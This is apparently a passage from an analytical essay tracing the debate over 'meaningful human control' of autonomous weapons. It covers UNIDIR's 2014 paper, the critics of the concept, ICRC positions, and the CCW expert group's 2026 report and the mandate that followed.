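In a blog post that UNIDIR cites, Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that a set of minimum standards proposed at the May meeting was too strict, because many uncontroversial weapons would fail it. Horowitz and Scharre later made the same argument against ICRAC's standards. ICRAC wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. It also wanted people to take an active part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

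Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They are right that no commander could have full awareness. Their comparison with a rock is weaker, because a rock lands within seconds and can't pick a different target on the way, whereas a Harpy can search for hours. The longer a weapon operates and the more it selects its own targets, the more it matters whether someone can stop it.

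Their own account of meaningful human control has three parts:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

This is close to Article 36's original list, and Horowitz and Scharre preferred that group's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness. They gave the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds and relies entirely on sensors and computers, but knows what the missile does and, unlike the person with the fire button, can judge whether the shot is lawful.

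Horowitz and Scharre, however, assumed that people had meaningful control over weapons as armed forces already use them, and built their test from what those uses had in common. Hardly any weapon in ordinary use could fail such a test. They defended this partly by arguing that states wouldn't adopt a definition that ruled out accepted weapons. That is a good prediction about diplomacy, but it doesn't show that people really control those weapons.

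Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. In a footnote, Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of a weapon striking the wrong target when possibly no human is responsible for the error. Yet they also count human-supervised defensive systems, which at least 30 countries had, among the weapons under meaningful control. The Patriot example casts doubt on that classification, as do Bode's findings on air defence systems.

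### Does existing law already require human control?

In 2014, Austria said that weapons without meaningful human control violate international humanitarian law, and Croatia wanted states to recognise such control as a fundamental element of that law. In September 2026, Turkey denied that any such rule existed. A customary rule needs consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law requires it, and Turkey argued that practice was still forming, though it supported human control as policy. Israel also denied that human judgement and control were a standalone rule.

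The ICRC's position lies between these. It told the GGE that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. In the ICRC's view, this follows from existing rules, because attackers must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) tied the draft's predictability requirements to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

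The ICRC's reasoning is convincing, because someone who can't foresee or limit a weapon's effects can't obey that ban, but it doesn't settle how long a judgement remains valid. Much of the practical dispute is about this question. Ireland argued that a decision made once, before activation, means less the longer the weapon operates, so people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout. Singapore objected that in air defence, where threats arrive in seconds, nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposal didn't demand constant control. If the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to apply it then, and the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I requires reassessment when circumstances change.

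A judgement made before activation may well be enough for an interceptor that flies for a few seconds, but relying on one is much harder to defend for a weapon that searches for nine hours.

Whether states need a new treaty is a separate question from what existing law requires. Russia and the United States say that existing law suffices. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that others want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, since IHL places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. Someone could agree entirely with the ICRC about what the law requires and still want a treaty that makes it explicit.

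### Can one standard fit every weapon?

The American objection to a single threshold is persuasive if the threshold is a number, such as a maximum search area or a minimum time for deliberation. Any figure strict enough for a loitering munition over a city would probably rule out a ship's missile defence. But the ICRC pointed out that the measures under discussion in 2026 set no such figures. Stop Killer Robots argued that the level of control should always be the same (sufficient), while the measures needed to achieve it may vary. The rule of proportionality already works like this, since it applies to both a rifle shot and an air strike, though nobody expects the same calculation for each.

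The remaining dispute is whether some measures should be compulsory for every autonomous weapon. The ICRC thought they should be. Israel regarded the listed measures as practical tools that may help in particular circumstances, and the United States doubted that requirements such as the ability to switch the weapon off would always be necessary. Compulsory measures could exclude a few weapons that are lawful in some settings, but optional ones would let each government, including those with strong reasons to require little control, decide how much is enough.

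### Does vagueness help or harm?

India called meaningful human control vague in 2014, and many people who like the idea would agree. Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition it might become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or lead to bad policy if it entered international discussions. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody knows what the concept means in practice and that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

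The alternatives to "meaningful human control" are hardly more exact, so vagueness is a poor reason to prefer one of them. "Appropriate", "good faith" and "care" all need interpreting. Predictability is also unclear, though it sounds technical. Russia told the GGE that it still didn't understand what the term meant or how anyone would apply it. According to another United Nations transcript, Australia wanted weapons to be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable, which leaves open how much is enough.

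Norway still thought in 2026 that "human judgement and control" gave useful intuitive guidance. That may be enough for diplomats, but an officer deciding whether twenty seconds is long enough to review a target needs to know what the review must include, and the word "meaningful" doesn't specify this. Human Rights Watch had accepted either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in its January statement because it cared more about what the text required than which term it used.

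## What later studies and UN texts took up

Much of the writing about autonomous weapons since 2014 resembles UNIDIR's paper, but that doesn't prove the paper influenced it. Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" before the paper did, the ICRC was already discussing critical functions, and armed forces have long limited where and when they use a weapon. Citations are better evidence of influence, though a citation may show only that someone read the paper.

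### Who cited the paper

CNAS drew attention to the paper within months. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made more use of it in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), where she borrowed UNIDIR's description of the principle as "intuitively appealing" and cited the paper for the question of what people must control. But she traced the first influential use of the phrase "meaningful human control" to a briefing by the campaign group Article 36 for the May 2014 meeting.

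Crootof took that question further, drawing on Horowitz and Scharre. Even if people must control each attack, that control might cover the reason for attacking a target, the amount of force, who is harmed, or the time and place. Several people may also share control. For example, one commander might set the rules of engagement, another order the attack and a third person carry it out, each controlling something different.

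Later legal scholars have cited the paper as a general overview of meaningful human control and quoted its observation about British and American policy. Diplomatic texts are harder to connect to the paper because they often don't give sources. The draft elements of December 2025, for example, cite no studies.

### Attempts to answer UNIDIR's questions

UNIDIR had left "meaningful", "human" and "control" for states to define. For the 2016 expert meeting, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote a briefing for Article 36 that started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and the person in the group's fire-button example isn't really in control. As Crootof reports, Article 36 asked that year for four things:

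- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.
- Accurate information for the user about the technology, the context and the outcome sought.
- Timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time.
- Accountability to a certain standard.

Article 36's 2013 list already included information, human action and accountability. The later additions were predictability and intervention, both of which UNIDIR had discussed in 2014. Moyes had attended UNIDIR's meetings, so UNIDIR could have got these ideas from him, or he from UNIDIR.

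The ICRC's 2016 position is even closer to UNIDIR's parameters. The ICRC wanted strict limits on the weapon's task, targets, surroundings, area and time of operation, as well as human oversight and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It may have taken some of this from UNIDIR, but it had held its own expert meeting in March 2014. According to a United Nations transcript of the GGE's session on 1 September 2026, the ICRC has also argued that such measures reflect how armed forces already use weapons, so the two lists could be similar because both describe that practice.

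Crootof noticed that such lists shift the disagreement to new terms. States that adopted Horowitz and Scharre's version would argue about "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful". This is still progress, because an instructor can check whether an operator knows where the target is and how long the weapon will search, but can't check directly whether the operator's control is meaningful.

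Crootof also defended some vagueness, because states find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. The "floor" in the article's title limits that freedom by ruling out any interpretation of meaningful human control that conflicts with distinction, proportionality or precautions, or takes priority over them. A commander couldn't excuse an indiscriminate attack, for instance, by saying that a human had approved it. This safeguard is sensible, but most of the dispute is about how much more than existing law the concept requires.

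Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini addressed the separate problem that no single level of control seems to suit every weapon. They proposed that the required control should vary with the weapon and how people use it, with strict control as the default unless states agree on an exception. The American standard of appropriate judgement also varies, but it lets each government decide what is appropriate. Under their proposal, a government that wanted to use a Harpy with little supervision would first have to persuade other states, which makes the proposal both attractive and hard to negotiate.

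UNIDIR returned to definitions in the sixth paper of its series, a 2017 primer, and has more recently worked on practical cases. The UN's disarmament office lists a UNIDIR event on 3 March 2026 that introduced a field manual on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons (UNODA, 2026). The manual contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide a legal analysis. In July, UNIDIR published a compendium of scenarios, which it used in four morning workshops during the GGE's final session.

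Scenarios are a good way to get states to work through hard questions, as UNIDIR had urged in 2014. But these scenarios focus on compliance with IHL, which UNIDIR had considered too narrow a frame at the time. UNIDIR may have chosen that focus without changing its mind, since the delegates were negotiating mostly over IHL by 2026 and it would make sense to train them in it.

### From "some kind of human control" to a draft

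In his report on the April 2015 expert meeting, the chair, Michael Biontino, noted what seemed to be a widespread understanding that an acceptable weapon needs "some kind of human control", but several states found meaningful human control too vague and subjective to add much. He also recorded the view that the concept might be useful as policy but shouldn't become a legal criterion, because it could make existing targeting law ambiguous. This view is close to UNIDIR's distinction between a frame and a norm, except that UNIDIR thought a norm might be possible later.

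In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles also call for "human-machine interaction", whose quality and extent depend on the context and the weapon. States thus accepted that the quality of this interaction matters, but the principles don't include the campaigners' term, "meaningful human control".

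In 2023 the GGE received a stronger mandate, to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus without prejudging whether it would be binding. From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. For a time, the text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair also wrote a background paper on that phrase and the critical functions, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). In September 2025 delegations were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

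The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers much of the same ground as UNIDIR's eight parameters.

| UNIDIR's parameter | December 2025 draft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A human assesses the legal effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets; users understand what the weapon can do | Close |
| Space | Limits on geographical scope; a defined perimeter | Close, with no maximum area |
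| Time | Limits on duration | Close, with no maximum time |
| Predictability | A ban on use when people can't anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Firmer than UNIDIR's list |
| Target | Limits on target types; use only against military objects | Partial, with no express rule on targeting people |
| Role | No distinction between stationary and mobile weapons | Absent |
| Compliance | Use only in accordance with IHL | Partial, with no answer on acceptable error rates |
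| Verification | Legal reviews, voluntary exchanges between states, internal investigations | Weak, with no outside checks |

The draft also contains two useful measures that UNIDIR's list lacked: a limit on how many engagements a weapon can carry out by itself, and the power to stop it. But the draft provides for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a weapon that nobody could call back would meet this requirement if it destroyed itself at the end of its mission.

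Under the draft, states "should" take most of these measures, but weapons with unforeseeable effects are prohibited. The draft also treats judgement and control as a means of complying with international law. UNIDIR had hoped the concept would also bring in ethics, but the draft only briefly mentions "due regard for ethical considerations".

### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The chair had circulated a draft in July and a revised one only the day before adoption. The group spent much of the final week discussing which weapons the text covered and what it should require of people.

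On the first question, Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the report's adopted wording with earlier drafts. That wording covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari objects that in a network, one sensor might find the target, another confirm it and any of several weapons strike it, so it may be impossible to know beforehand which combination makes up the autonomous weapon.

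Sari's point also bears on UNIDIR's question of what people must control. If the "weapon" is a set of machines that changes from one attack to the next, it is hard to say what controlling it would involve. Control over the attack and its effects is easier to understand, and the ICRC defended this kind of control at the talks.

The adopted wording also requires that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had explicitly included weapons that could be used only to damage objects, so people may now argue about whether a system for shooting down rockets is included. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before adoption that a system's capability counts, not its purpose or primary function. He also explained that a weapon isn't excluded if it picks targets from a class that people have given it. A Harpy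 looking for certain radar signals would therefore seem to be covered, while a missile sent against one formation that an officer has identified might not be.

The debate over the human role was partly about word order. In the final week, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control needed to comply with the law. Norway considered even the old phrase "already a major concession", but was reluctantly willing to accept the change if the rest of the text kept its substance.

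Pakistan feared that if "human" no longer applied to "control", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty also asked states to attach "human" to both words. The chair's proposal partly met this concern by specifying that humans exercise control, directly or indirectly. But Nigeria warned that "indirectly" mustn't permit nominal involvement, and Bangladesh that it mustn't make the human role remote or procedural.

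Pakistan also objected to the word "provided". Under the proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly provided they determined that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan thought this determination could then replace the control it was supposed to guide. The objection reopened the old dispute over whether control can be complete before launch.

States and the ICRC also disagreed about the measures. The chair's September proposal left out the number of engagements, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC all asked for it to be restored. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a house may be a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. If the soldiers leave during a long search for targets, the weapon may destroy a civilian home.

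At a preparatory meeting the week after the report was adopted, the chair called the outcome "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures.

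Critics thought states had given up too much to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final text "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States, among others. States had removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch also complained that the text now covered only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

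The narrower legal scope may make little difference if the chair's description is accurate, because Norway had pointed out that a similar American phrase would still include human rights law wherever it applies in armed conflict. Predictability partly survives, since the chair said people must be able to understand the weapon's anticipated effects. The removal of design and development is a more serious cut. Israel had named system design as one way for people to exercise judgement, and if governments can count design as control, designers should have matching duties. But the chair mentioned measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so the text may not leave designers out altogether.

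A few hours before adoption, Turkey put on record that the remaining references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and don't require constant direct control. It added that paragraph 36D, on mission parameters, allows autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. Turkey understood "must" in the text to reflect only the obligations each state already has.

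Turkey and the critics can both be right, because the report isn't a treaty and so creates no new legal standard, and it is also weaker than the December draft in several places. Turkey's statement doesn't bind anyone else's interpretation, but it shows how a government can join a consensus on human control while committing itself to very little, as one would expect from UNIDIR's account of the two meanings of "control". Russia went further at the preparatory meeting, where it called human control an important element in complying with the law and wanted states to choose the forms and methods of that control themselves.

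### The mandate of November 2026

The GGE had asked the treaty's Review Conference in November to endorse its elements and to decide by consensus how to continue the work. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Halfway through the conference the figure had risen to 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

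The talks failed because all 128 parties had to agree. The Guardian reported that they broke down just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays that report, the conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that the conference left the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should have legal force.

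The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. Austria had warned in September that another mandate just to deliberate wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes. States now have a text to work on, but any one of them can still block a stricter account of human control, and they will draft the text without knowing whether it will bind them.
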